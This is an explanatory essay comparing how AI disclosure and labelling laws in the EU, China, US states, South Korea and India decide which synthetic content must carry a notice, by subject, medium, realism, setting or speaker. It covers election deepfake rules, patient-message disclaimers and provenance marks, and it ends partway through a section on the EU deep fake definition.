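# Should AI disclosure duties depend on the subject matter of the content?

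## What is an AI disclosure duty, and what can decide whether it applies?

An AI disclosure duty is a rule that requires someone to tell people that an AI system produced all or part of a text, image, video or sound recording. The most far-reaching Western example is Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which has applied since 2 August 2026. China's current labelling system dates from January 2023, and fuller rules followed in September 2025. In the United States, some states have imposed narrower duties for campaign material, messages from a doctor's office and commercials with computer-generated actors. Some social media companies also have labelling rules.

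Each AI disclosure rule needs a test for which content must carry a notice, and the tests in use differ widely. A California clinic must disclose that AI wrote a message if it is about a patient's health, but not if it is about the bill. A New York advertiser must disclose a computer-generated actor whatever the ad is selling. The dispute is over whether the duty should depend on the content's subject, or instead on its medium or how real it looks.

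A rule also needs to set a minimum level of AI involvement that triggers the duty. The EU duty to mark AI output excludes standard editing, and California's equivalent excludes "minor modification" such as cropping or a change of colour. Without a minimum, the duty can cover trivial edits. When India's government proposed an amendment to its IT rules in 2025, Tattle (2025), an Indian civic technology group, objected that the draft wording would cover changes to brightness or contrast, photo filters, and possibly text that someone had run through an AI spell-checker.

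### Labels and marks, providers and deployers

A visible label is a notice that people perceive without any tool, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken sentence at the start of a recording. A machine-readable mark is a watermark or piece of metadata that software can detect but people do not normally notice. California calls these "manifest" and "latent", according to the state Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The Chinese rules call them "explicit" and "implicit" labels in AGORA's English text, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

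Marks and labels cannot simply replace each other. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that must label a deep fake cannot rely on the watermark already in the file, because viewers would never see it. But a mark can lead to a label. Under the Chinese measures, a platform must check the metadata of what users post. If the metadata shows that the content is synthetic, the platform adds a notice saying so. If there is no mark but the user declares the content AI-made, the platform states that it *might* be synthetic. If there is neither mark nor declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it states that the content is *suspected* to be synthetic.

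Both forms have known weaknesses. The sponsor of the California bill warned that some marking methods do not survive file compression, added noise or a change of file type, and that visible labels lead people to assume unlabelled content is authentic. California acted on the second concern. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the state dropped its requirement that makers of AI generators offer users a visible label, but kept the requirement to embed a mark.

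The other distinction concerns who must act. In EU law, a provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Broadly, providers must mark content and deployers must label it. If a software firm sells an image generator and an advertising agency uses it to put a celebrity into a commercial, the firm must make sure that the file carries a mark, and the agency must make sure that viewers see a label. The agency's designers are not themselves deployers, and neither is a client that ordered the commercial without deciding how the agency used AI. A company that builds a generator and uses it for its own deep fakes has both duties. A platform that only hosts the result has neither, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

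Other jurisdictions divide disclosure duties differently. China, for example, places them on generator services, platforms and ordinary users, who must declare synthetic content when they post it. A generator service may provide content without a visible label if the user asks, provided that it has explained the user's labelling obligations and keeps the logs for at least six months.

The division of duties between providers and deployers limits which tests a rule can use. When someone generates a picture of a crowded hospital ward, the provider knows that the output is an image, but the deployer knows whether it will illustrate a novel or a false report of an epidemic. Duties on providers therefore tend to be broad and to ignore subject. The EU requires marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, with a few exceptions, and China requires metadata in generated files generally. Duties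 to show a visible label are much more selective, so the argument about subject matter is mostly about visible labels.

### The coverage tests

Under a subject test, whether the duty applies depends on what the content is about. California's AB 3030 applies to AI-written messages "pertaining to patient clinical information" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). This leaves out messages about appointments and billing, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

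A medium test depends on the type of content. California's AI Transparency Act requires marks only in images, video and audio. LexBlog notes that legislators removed "text" from the operative provisions, but the word remains in the definition of a generative AI system.

Under a realism test, the duty applies if someone could mistake the content for an authentic record. The EU's deep fake rule works this way, so an AI image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower needs no label, while a generated speech by a politician's double does.

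Rules can also depend on where the content appears, such as in a paid advertisement, a patient message or a news page. New York's law on "synthetic performers", in force since 9 June 2026, applies only to advertisements. Other rules apply only at certain times. California's AB 2655 of 2024 imposed removal and disclosure obligations on large platforms during the four months before an election, and opponents challenged it in court.

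Under a speaker test, the duty depends on who publishes the content. EU law counts only professional users as deployers, so a company that makes a deep fake and posts it on social media must label it, but a private person who does the same has no duty to.

Finally, a rule can depend on whether a human has reviewed the content and takes responsibility for it. The EU's duty to label AI-written text on matters of public interest does not apply if a person has reviewed the substance, not just the spelling, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility. Under AB 3030's looser exemption, a message needs no disclaimer once a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed it.

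Hardly any law uses only one of these tests. New York's statute is mostly a setting rule, but it excludes audio-only advertisements, advertisements in which AI only translates a human performer, and promotion of films or games that use the synthetic performer in the same way, according to Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated “Synthetic Performers”*. Even China's system, the broadest by medium, requires visible labels only where public confusion is likely, according to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

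| Rule | Tests it combines | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU label for deep fakes | medium (image, audio, video), realism, speaker | professional deployers |
| EU label for text | medium (text), subject, speaker, absence of human review | professional deployers |
| California AB 3030 | subject, setting (patient messages), speaker, absence of human review | clinics and other health facilities |
| New York synthetic performers | setting (advertisements), medium (not audio alone), realism | businesses that produce the advertisement |
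| China, visible labels | medium (almost all), likelihood of public confusion | generator services, with further duties on platforms and users |
| California AI Transparency Act, marks | medium (image, video, audio) | makers of AI generators |

Under most of these rules, the duty applies only if the content passes every test, so each added test narrows the rule. Only the California marks come close to having a single test, and the public can't see them.

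### What a coverage test stands in for

Lawmakers care how content was made and what it is about because of the harm it might do. A voter might believe a faked confession, or a customer might buy something because an invented customer recommended it. The direct way to target such harm would be to judge each item by the harm it could cause, and Twitter once had a policy close to that. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* describes the policy as based on whether the media was synthetic or manipulated, whether someone shared it deceptively, and whether it could cause harm.

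Such judgements require somebody to work out intent, audience and likely consequences for every post, which takes a lot of work and gives whoever does it a good deal of power. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* explains that policymakers often use the method of manipulation as a proxy for its meaning because they would rather not leave a handful of platforms to decide what is misleading. A coverage test is thus a simpler substitute for "likely to cause harm", based on a guess made in advance about where harm will turn up.

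Synthetic-performer laws are meant to prevent deception, but a synthetic face or voice is what triggers the duty to disclose. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that New York's duty depends on whether the advertisement contains a defined asset, not on whether it misleads anyone. California passed a similar law in September 2026, and MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as "to prevent deceptive or misleading advertising practices".

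A stand-in can go wrong in two ways. The first is over-inclusion, where the rule covers harmless content. The European Commission's examples of deep fakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the past year's results. The company must label it, although it is hard to see who would be harmed if the executive had approved every word.

An under-inclusive rule misses harmful content. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a real clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, with one moment looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) recounts that the company's Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews its moderation decisions, agreed that the clip did not violate the manipulated-media policy because nobody had used AI to alter it. That policy was about removing posts rather than labelling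 them, but a disclosure duty limited to AI would miss the same kind of clip.

A rule that requires fewer needless labels usually misses more harmful content. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI-made videos in a day, and 50 of them would seriously mislead someone. A rule that covers 200 videos, including 40 of those 50, produces 160 needless labels and misses 10 harmful videos. A narrower rule that covers 60 videos, including 25 of the 50, produces 35 needless labels but misses 25 harmful videos. Which rule is better depends on how much harm a needless label does compared with a missed video.

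A test should also be reliable, so that two people who apply it to the same item reach the same answer. If platforms are to apply it to millions of posts, software should reach that answer too. Some tests are nearly mechanical, such as whether a file is a video or whether an election is less than four months away. Deciding whether content is realistic takes judgement. The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment that considers the degree of resemblance, the message, the context and the likely audience, including children and elderly people who may be easier to fool. Classifying content by subject also takes judgement, and the Commission accepts that what counts as a matter of public interest can vary with time and context. Whether a human has reviewed a text can be hard for an outsider to check, because reviewed and unreviewed texts can look identical.

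The question about subject matter therefore has two parts. Does a rule make fewer errors of both kinds if it considers what content is about, either instead of or in addition to its medium and realism? And can people and machines apply that rule consistently enough for the improvement to survive in practice?

### What disclosure is for

The right test for whether a disclosure duty applies may depend on the duty's purpose, because lawmakers mean different things by "harm". The purpose they mention most is preventing deception. The EU guidelines list impersonation, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. A realism test fits that purpose well, because a cartoon of talking mice won't be mistaken for real footage, whatever its subject.

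A second aim is informed choice. In the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026), which announced a voluntary code, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke of "a right to know" whether AI has made or altered what people see, hear or read, and added that this matters most where content can shape public debate. This aim applies even when nobody has been fooled. An AI-written message about a patient's results may be accurate, and the patient may still want to know where it came from before acting on it. AB 3030 accordingly requires the clinic to give a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. This aim gives a stronger reason to let subject and setting decide whether a duty applies, because people have more reason to care about the origin of medical advice than about the origin of a parking reminder.

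Disclosure can also serve accountability. The head of the technology bureau at China's internet regulator, in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, presents labelling as a way to establish which content is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. Tracing content to its source requires marks on nearly all of it, almost regardless of its subject. The EU's exception for reviewed text serves accountability differently, by letting a publisher omit the label once a person or organisation that readers can identify takes legal responsibility for the text.

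Some disclosure laws protect people outside the audience. The American actors' union backed California's law on synthetic performers, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it partly as a measure to protect workers. An actor who loses a job to a generated figure suffers much the same harm whatever the commercial was about and whether or not viewers were deceived.

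## How do rules limited to one subject work?

The best-known subject-specific disclosure rules cover election campaigns, messages to patients and product endorsements. Each rule also has other conditions, which often determine whether anyone has to show a notice.

### Election laws in the US states

Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes (realistic fakes used in campaigns) in 2019. Most other states' laws date from 2024 or later. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont passed theirs in the first half of 2026, according to the *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill list from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. By July 2026, 31 states had such laws, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) gave 29 in August, while Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least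 one deepfake law since 2019*, counted 33 for the election site Ballotpedia, two of them no longer in effect. The differences seem to come mostly from how each count treats laws that have expired or that courts have struck down.

Vermont's Act 75 is a short example with most of the usual parts. *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) requires anyone who knowingly distributes a certain kind of fake in the 90 days before an election to attach a prescribed notice.

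Vermont's law applies only to fake images, audio recordings and video recordings of a person's appearance, speech or conduct. It doesn't cover written text, so an invented quotation in a leaflet needs no notice even if a chatbot wrote it. The definition covers fakes made with "digital technology, including artificial intelligence", so ordinary editing software is enough. Meta's policy on manipulated media didn't cover the looped clip of President Biden and his granddaughter because it was made without AI. In Vermont the clip would count as synthetic media, but it would need a notice only if it also met the law's other conditions.

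To meet the next condition, a recording must look to a reasonable person like a realistic representation of a candidate and injure that candidate's reputation. Alternatively, it can show any individual trying to unduly influence an election by giving voters materially false information. The condition covers a fabricated bribery confession by a candidate for governor and a fake video of a town clerk announcing the wrong polling day. An invented scene of a candidate pulling a child from a river probably needs no notice, because it injures nobody's reputation.

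Other states define the subject differently. The Arizona Legislature's *election communications; deepfakes; prohibition* (2024) covers only fakes of a candidate who is on the ballot, and only if the maker knows the depiction is false and intends to injure the candidate's reputation. The Oregon Legislature's *Relating to the use of artificial intelligence in campaign communications* (2024) covers any message for or against a clearly identified candidate or ballot measure, regardless of injury, so even flattering fakes can break the law. One of the state's two open investigations in July 2026 concerned a county commission candidate who may have used AI-generated images of herself. Tennessee's 2026 law appears broader still. State and Federal Communications (2026), a compliance firm, summarises it as requiring a disclaimer on political advertisements made wholly or partly with generative AI.

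Among states whose election deepfake laws apply only for a set period before a vote, 90 days is the most common window. Texas uses 30 days, and Colorado uses 60 days before a primary and 90 before a general election. Oregon's law applies all year. The usual argument for a window is that a fake released days or hours before a vote leaves no time to debunk it, as Public Citizen points out. But with a fixed window, a single day can decide whether a fake needs a notice. For a vote on 3 November, a 90-day window opens on 5 August, so a fake posted on 4 August needs no notice, but anyone who shares the same file a day later must add one.

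Vermont prescribes the exact wording of its notice, which must state that someone made or altered the media with digital technology and that the speech or conduct it shows never happened. California's AB 2355 requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. California's notice is a process-based label, which tells viewers how someone made the content. Vermont's also tells them that the event never happened, which is probably what a voter most needs to know. Arizona allows any wording that would make clear to a reasonable person that the message includes AI-generated content.

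The required size and duration of the notice also vary by state. In Vermont, the notice must stay on screen for the whole video, in text that an average viewer can easily read. Michigan requires only four seconds, and in print the notice must match the size of most of the other text, as Jefferson Public Radio (2024) reported. A 30-second campaign commercial in Michigan can therefore show a fake for 26 seconds without a notice. For audio, Vermont requires a spoken notice at the start and end, and at least every two minutes in recordings longer than two minutes. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to contain the disclosure, the tool that made the fake, and the date and time of its creation.

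### Who is liable and who is exempt

Someone generates a campaign fake, a campaign or donor pays for it, a station or platform carries it, and members of the public share it. State laws differ on which of them must disclose it. Arizona puts the duty on the "creator", the person who uses AI or other software to generate the fake and then distributes it. The company that supplied the software and people who merely repost the fake have no duty there. Vermont's law is broader and covers anyone who distributes a fake they know to be deceptive. Many state laws bind only political campaigns and leave out ordinary social media users, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

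Vermont then exempts most of the intermediaries. Internet services are not liable for what others post on them, and stations and websites are not liable for advertisements they are paid to run. Stations are exempt because federal law requires them to carry candidates' advertisements and restricts their power to censor those advertisements. Without the exemption, a station could face a state penalty for airing an advertisement it was obliged to air. The Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *What You Need to Know About Use of Deceptive & Fraudulent Synthetic Media* (2026) tells members to advise a customer who brings in an unlabelled fake to add the notice. If the customer refuses, the station can run it without penalty.

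News organisations have a lighter duty. A broadcaster may show the fake in a newscast if it makes clear that its authenticity is in question, and a newspaper may publish it if it states that the material misrepresents the person shown. Satire and parody need no notice. Most states have similar exemptions, and deciding whether something counts as satire can be as hard as deciding whether it looks real.

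Penalties range from modest fines in some states to prison in others. Vermont fines knowing and intentional violators up to $1,000, or up to $15,000 for a repeat offence within five years committed with intent to cause violence or bodily harm. Arizona charges a civil penalty for each day that an unlabelled fake circulates. In Louisiana, an offender whose fake damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters can go to prison for up to two years. Vermont also lets a candidate misrepresented by a fake ask a court to stop its distribution, which is likely to matter more than a fine in the last week of a campaign.

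### A dispute about realism in Oregon

Oregon's law took effect in March 2024 but was not tested until 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress in May, had posted unlabelled AI videos attacking the Democratic incumbent, Janelle Bynum. Jefferson Public Radio's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026) describes one in which Bynum, who has claws, and Governor Tina Kotek, whose eyes glow red, torment terrified children in front of a statue of a winged goat.

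The videos were clearly about politics, but Oregon requires disclosure only when a reasonable person would believe that a depiction shows a real individual doing something that did not occur. Lockwood told state officials that the videos were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for real footage, and pointed out that the law exempts satire. The investigation was still open in August, with a possible fine of up to $10,000. If his argument succeeds, an AI-made campaign video about a named member of Congress, with more than 300,000 views on Facebook, will not have needed a notice.

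Oregon's definition of synthetic media also requires that a recording give a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version". That makes sense for doctored footage of a real speech, but a video generated from a written prompt has no original version, so a defendant could argue that it falls outside the definition.

Lockwood also posted what appeared to be an AI-generated scene of rioters in black swarming Trump supporters in Portland. That scene is far easier to believe than the claws. A law like Arizona's would not cover it, because it shows no candidate.

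### States that ban election fakes

Some states prohibit deceptive election fakes even if they carry a notice. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas, but Oregon should not be on the list because its statute requires a disclosure and contains no ban. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted three bans and 28 disclosure laws in June 2026, as Stefani Langehennig of the University of Denver reports in the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Ryan also counts four bans, but apparently includes a California law that a federal judge struck down in 2025.

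Maryland's ban took effect on 1 June 2026 and is not limited to a set period before an election. It covers realistic but false depictions of any person, not only candidates. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026), prosecutors must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly and used the fake to produce materially false information. They must also show an intent, such as influencing someone's vote or misrepresenting how to vote, and that the fake harmed, or was meant to harm, a voter, a potential voter or a petition. The law does not define that harm. Langehennig notes that misleading voters about a candidate does not automatically establish a violation, so the ban might not cover a fabricated confession, even though it looks much stricter than a labelling rule. A conviction carries up to five years in prison.

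| State | What the fake must show | When the law applies | Does a notice make it lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | a candidate whose reputation it injures, or a person giving voters materially false information | 90 days before an election | yes |
| Arizona | a candidate on the ballot, with intent to injure the candidate's reputation | 90 days before an election | yes |
| Oregon | a realistic individual, in a message for or against a candidate or measure | all year | yes |
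| Maryland | any person, with intent to influence or mislead voters and actual or intended harm | all year | no |

Every law in the table covers only fakes that look real. The subject test excludes cooking videos and film trailers, and the realism test then mostly determines which campaign material is covered.

### Federal law and the 2026 midterms

No federal statute requires campaigns to disclose deepfakes. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) said in June that federal law did not yet regulate the field, and Axios reported the same in August. House Democrats said that month that they would push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained power in the November midterms. In December 2025, the White House issued an order aimed at state AI laws that it saw as obstructing national policy. In May 2026, Public Citizen urged Congress not to override the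 states.

State laws therefore governed the midterm campaigns, and they left gaps. Louisiana's law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of someone running for Congress needs no AI notice there. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads in the 2026 cycle that used AI, with total spending of nearly $80 million. About seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. Many of those may have been legal, since the count includes uses of AI that deceive nobody.

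### How the EU defines a political advertisement

The EU has a separate law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label that identifies them as such, names the sponsor and any election they concern, and discloses whether the sponsor used targeting techniques. This label is required whether or not anyone used AI. If the advertisement also contains a deep fake, the AI Act requires its own label.

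The regulation shows how lawmakers can turn "politics" into a legal category. It covers the preparation, placement and distribution of messages, normally for payment, through in-house work or as part of a campaign. Such a message counts as political advertising if it comes from or on behalf of a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or an elected official, unless it is purely private or purely commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour, or a legislative or regulatory process at any level from the EU to a town council.

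The definition thus depends more on speaker and purpose than on topic. A party's paid message about recycling is political because a party sent it. A charity's might be political if parliament is debating a packaging bill and the charity wants to change the vote, but not if the charity only wants people to rinse their jars. For such cases, the regulation lists features to weigh, including the content, language, sponsor, timing, audience and objective. The definition excludes official information on how to vote and opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

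Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop running political advertisements in the EU before the regulation applied. It argued that the definition could cover a very wide range of issues that it could not reliably identify at scale, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections across 27 countries. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would end political, electoral and social-issue advertising in the EU from October, citing unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty. The definition was only part of the reason, since both companies also had other objections, notably to the limits on targeting. As a result, two of the largest advertising platforms have few paid political messages to label in the EU. Unpaid political posts stayed up, and a deep fake in one of them needs a label only under the AI Act.

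### Messages from the doctor's office

California's AB 3030 has no realism test, which is the main limit on the scope of the election laws. A clinic must disclose that AI wrote a message about a patient's health even if the patient would never have mistaken it for a doctor's own words. AB 3030 is limited instead by who sends the message and what it is about, and it applies only if no human has reviewed the message.

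Wrigley's *California AB 3030*, a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists health facilities, clinics, solo physicians' offices and group practices as bound by the law. "Health facility" includes general and psychiatric hospitals and nursing facilities, and "clinic" includes outpatient dentists, optometrists and podiatrists. A technology company that offers a medical chatbot directly to the public is not on the list. A patient who asks her clinic's chatbot about her test results will see a notice, but AB 3030 does not require one if she asks a general chatbot on her phone.

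The subject test is whether the message contains "information relating to the health status of a patient". Most messages are easy to classify, but some mix clinical and clerical matters. For example, a reminder to book the next chemotherapy session is about scheduling but also reveals what the patient is being treated for, so a cautious clinic would probably add the notice.

The clinic must put the disclaimer at the beginning of a letter or email and keep it visible throughout an online chat or video. In an audio message, the clinic must have it spoken at the start and the end.

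The law exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has reviewed. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* describes the bill as it stood in June 2024, when it still included a notice stating that AI had generated the message and a human had reviewed it. The signed law has no such notice, so a patient cannot tell a reviewed AI message from one that a doctor typed. The exemption gives clinics a reason to check what AI writes, but it also means patients are told less.

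The state enforces the rule through existing health law. A licensed facility can face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and the state's medical boards handle violations by physicians.

### Artificial endorsers in South Korea

South Korea's rule responds to fraudulent advertisements in which an invented doctor or a faked celebrity recommends a product. Since 1 June 2026, the Korea Fair Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements have treated AI-generated people as a type of endorser, and an advertisement that uses one must label it a "virtual figure". According to Kim Chan-mi (2026), *Don't Be Fooled by AI Doctors... Ads Must Now Label 'Virtual Figures'*, the label in photos and videos must appear next to the figure for as long as the figure is on screen. In blogs and online forums, it must appear in the title or at the beginning of the post.

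The commission can still find a labelled advertisement misleading. For example, if a virtual figure claims to have lost ten kilos on a diet pill, the advertisement presents an experience that nobody had. Korea's rule differs in this way from the American election laws, under which adding a notice is usually enough to keep a fake in circulation, unless it breaks some other law.

The endorsement guidelines apply to products generally, so they are limited by setting rather than by product. South Korea has adopted a stricter rule for a single class of product. An amendment to its Cosmetics Act, promulgated on 26 May 2026 and due to take effect on 27 November, bans certain AI-generated audio, images and video in cosmetics advertising. According to ChemRadar's *South Korea Amends the Cosmetics Act to Prohibit Misleading Advertisements* (2026), the ban covers content that is hard to distinguish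 from the real thing and could mislead consumers into believing that doctors, pharmacists, professors or other experts recommend, certify or use the product.

An advertiser who uses AI to generate a professor of dermatology must label her if she recommends a mattress, but may be breaking a ban if she recommends a face cream. It is less clear whether a label would make the face cream advertisement legal. The ban depends on whether consumers could be misled, and an advertiser could argue that nobody would mistake a figure marked "virtual" for a real expert. The answer may depend on how much attention people pay to the label.

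South Korea had announced a much broader labelling duty. In December 2025, the government said it would require anyone who creates, edits and posts AI-generated photos or videos to label them (Kim Tong-Hyung, 2025, *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, Associated Press). It would also forbid platform users to remove the labels and require platforms to make sure that advertisers complied. It planned to revise the telecommunications act and related laws so that the duty could begin in early 2026. ChemRadar's summary from June 2026 lists the labelling requirement and the ban on removal among measures the government has introduced, but gives no statute or starting date for either, whereas the narrower rules on endorsers and cosmetics have both.

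### Why lawmakers narrow by subject

Legislators usually justify a subject limit by pointing to an area where people depend on trust and mistakes do serious harm. The Reason Foundation's *Vermont attempts to regulate political AI deepfakes* quotes Ruth Hardy, the senator who led Vermont's bill, as saying that it was about "making sure Vermonters can trust what they see and hear during an election". She added that it was not meant to stop satire or free speech. In Oregon, legislative staff cited federal advice that generative AI makes familiar kinds of attack faster, more sophisticated and much cheaper.

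The fact sheet for AB 3030 gave a reason specific to medicine. It argued that patients can take months to trust a provider and may struggle to understand who they are communicating with. If that puts them off, they may not get the care they need. This argument does not apply to a billing reminder, and amendments in June 2024 made clear that the duty covered only clinical information. South Korean officials cited older people's trouble telling whether content is AI-made and the spread of fake endorsements for food and pharmaceutical products.

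Free speech is another consideration, at least in the United States. Courts have struck down election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, and bans have had more constitutional problems than labels. The R Street Institute, a think tank, also points out that campaigns are familiar with disclosure because they already have to state who paid for an advertisement.

A narrow rule is also easier to assign to an existing regulator. Medical boards already supervise California's doctors, Korea's Fair Trade Commission polices endorsements, and Louisiana's board of ethics enforces the state's rule on campaign calls that imitate a public figure's voice. These bodies have complaint procedures, penalties and some idea of what conduct is normal in their field. They can also find the people they regulate. A clinic can lose its licence, but a medical board usually has nothing to take away from an anonymous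 account that posts a fake cure.

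## How do rules based on medium or realism work?

A rule that ignores subject matter can cover a video promoting a fake cure, even if nobody can identify the person behind the account that posted it. The rule can apply to the company whose software generated the video and the platform that carries it, and neither has to decide whether the video is about medicine. China and California both have rules of this type, and India combines one with a realism test. In the EU, whether an image, recording or video needs a visible label depends mainly on how realistic it is.

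### China covers almost every medium

Four Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator and the Ministry of Public Security, adopted the country's labelling measures on 7 March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*). They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*), which is almost everything a generator can produce for a human audience.

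The technical details are in a mandatory national standard that took effect on the same day, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). A visible label can be words, a symbol or a sound, and the law firm CMS notes that the service must put it at a specified position. The law firm DS Avocats gives the examples of a line reading "Generated by AI" at the top or bottom of a text and a watermark in the corner of a picture. Platforms then check what users post and add one of the three notices for confirmed, possible or suspected synthetic content.

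Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reported that large companies introduced watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools to comply with China's labeling rules. Zhipu AI added an "AI-generated" notice to its chatbot, Qingyan, and text that users copy from the chatbot includes a disclaimer, whether it is a dumpling recipe or a paragraph about an epidemic.

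Labels are easiest to remove from text. A video file can keep its metadata when it is copied, but pasted text has none, and a user can easily delete the disclaimer. China prohibits tampering with labels, but a platform has little evidence that a deleted disclaimer ever existed.

China's condition limiting visible labels to content likely to confuse the public predates the 2025 measures. Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* explains that the measures implement labelling requirements from earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for generating or altering media with AI.

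The measures have no scale of fines. Regulators punish violations under existing laws and regulations, so a company's risk depends on which of those it has also broken. The authorities also run enforcement campaigns, including a three-month national one against AI misuse that began in April 2025.

### California marks the file first and tells the viewer later

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. At first it applied only to AI generators with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026), so a small company's public image generator now has the same duty as a large company's. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for services that offer only their own films, television, games or interactive experiences, so the exemption now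 covers only video games.

The amended Act requires the provider to embed a mark in any image, video or audio that its system creates or alters, unless the change is minor. The mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Systems designed mainly to help people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.

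The provider must also offer a free tool that checks uploaded files or links for the provider's marks. The tool only has to recognise the output of that provider's system, so someone with a suspicious video might have to try several companies' tools. The law reduces this problem a little by letting providers send users to a shared third-party tool.

SB 1000 ended the duty to offer users a visible label, but AB 2713, passed the same day, will require large platforms to show viewers information about AI content (text in CalMatters, 2026). From 1 January 2027, these platforms must check content for provenance data, which describes where a file came from and how it has changed. If the data identifies the content as AI-generated or substantially altered by AI, the platform's interface must show this and name the system. Platforms must not knowingly remove the data. The duty applies to social media,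 file-sharing services, search engines and mass messaging services with more than two million unique monthly users.

This chain depends on the mark surviving. If someone makes a video with a generator that adds no mark, a Californian platform has nothing to detect and need not disclose anything. China also requires platforms to act on other traces of generation. California is trying to close the gap earlier in the chain. From 2027, websites that offer AI generators for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't add marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let customers embed provenance data in what they record, which could help people identify real footage as well as fakes.

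A provider that violates the Act owes $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general or a city attorney, can sue under the Act, so a viewer deceived by an unmarked fake cannot.

In its findings for SB 1000, the legislature named fraud, extortion, and misinformation about public health and elections as reasons for the law. But the duty covers generated content regardless of subject or harm, including a picture of a teapot as well as a ballot paper. Covering too much matters less for marks than for visible labels because nobody sees the marks.

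The EU's marking duty is similar. In a statement quoted in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, the chairs of the European working group on marking called the two sets of rules aligned, but the EU also requires marks on text. The European Commission excludes source code, single words, image captions and messages between AI systems that no human sees. It includes virtual reality, which it treats as video, and requires marks on both the pictures and the soundtrack of a video with sound.

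### India adds a realism test

India amended its IT rules in February 2026, with effect from 20 February (Bordoloi, 2026, *The 3-Hour Countdown*). The amendments apply to "synthetically generated information", which *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) describes as audio, visual or audio-visual material made or changed with AI or algorithms to look real. That description excludes AI-written articles and obvious cartoons.

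The final rules are narrower than the draft, which Tattle criticised for covering filters and brightness changes. They exempt routine edits made in good faith, accessibility improvements, and some educational or conceptual uses. The government also dropped the requirement that the label cover 10% of the visual area, and now asks only that it be "prominent". Film-makers can therefore use a smaller label, but two platforms could reasonably disagree about whether a label is large enough.

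Platforms must label lawful synthetic content and, where possible, add permanent metadata or an identifier that helps trace it. They must remove unlawful content within three hours of a valid order, down from 36. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, described both duties to parliament in August.

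A platform that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour, its legal protection from lawsuits over what its users post. This gives it a reason to label content when in doubt, since an unnecessary label does it little harm but a missing one could expose it to lawsuits. Free-speech advocates are more worried about the removal deadlines. Singh reports concern that platforms will rely on automated systems that cannot reliably tell a deepfake from parody or political commentary.

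### The EU's deep fake test

Under the AI Act, a deep fake is a picture, recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and gives a person the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. The European Commission split this definition into four conditions in its guidelines of 20 July 2026, and content must meet all of them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

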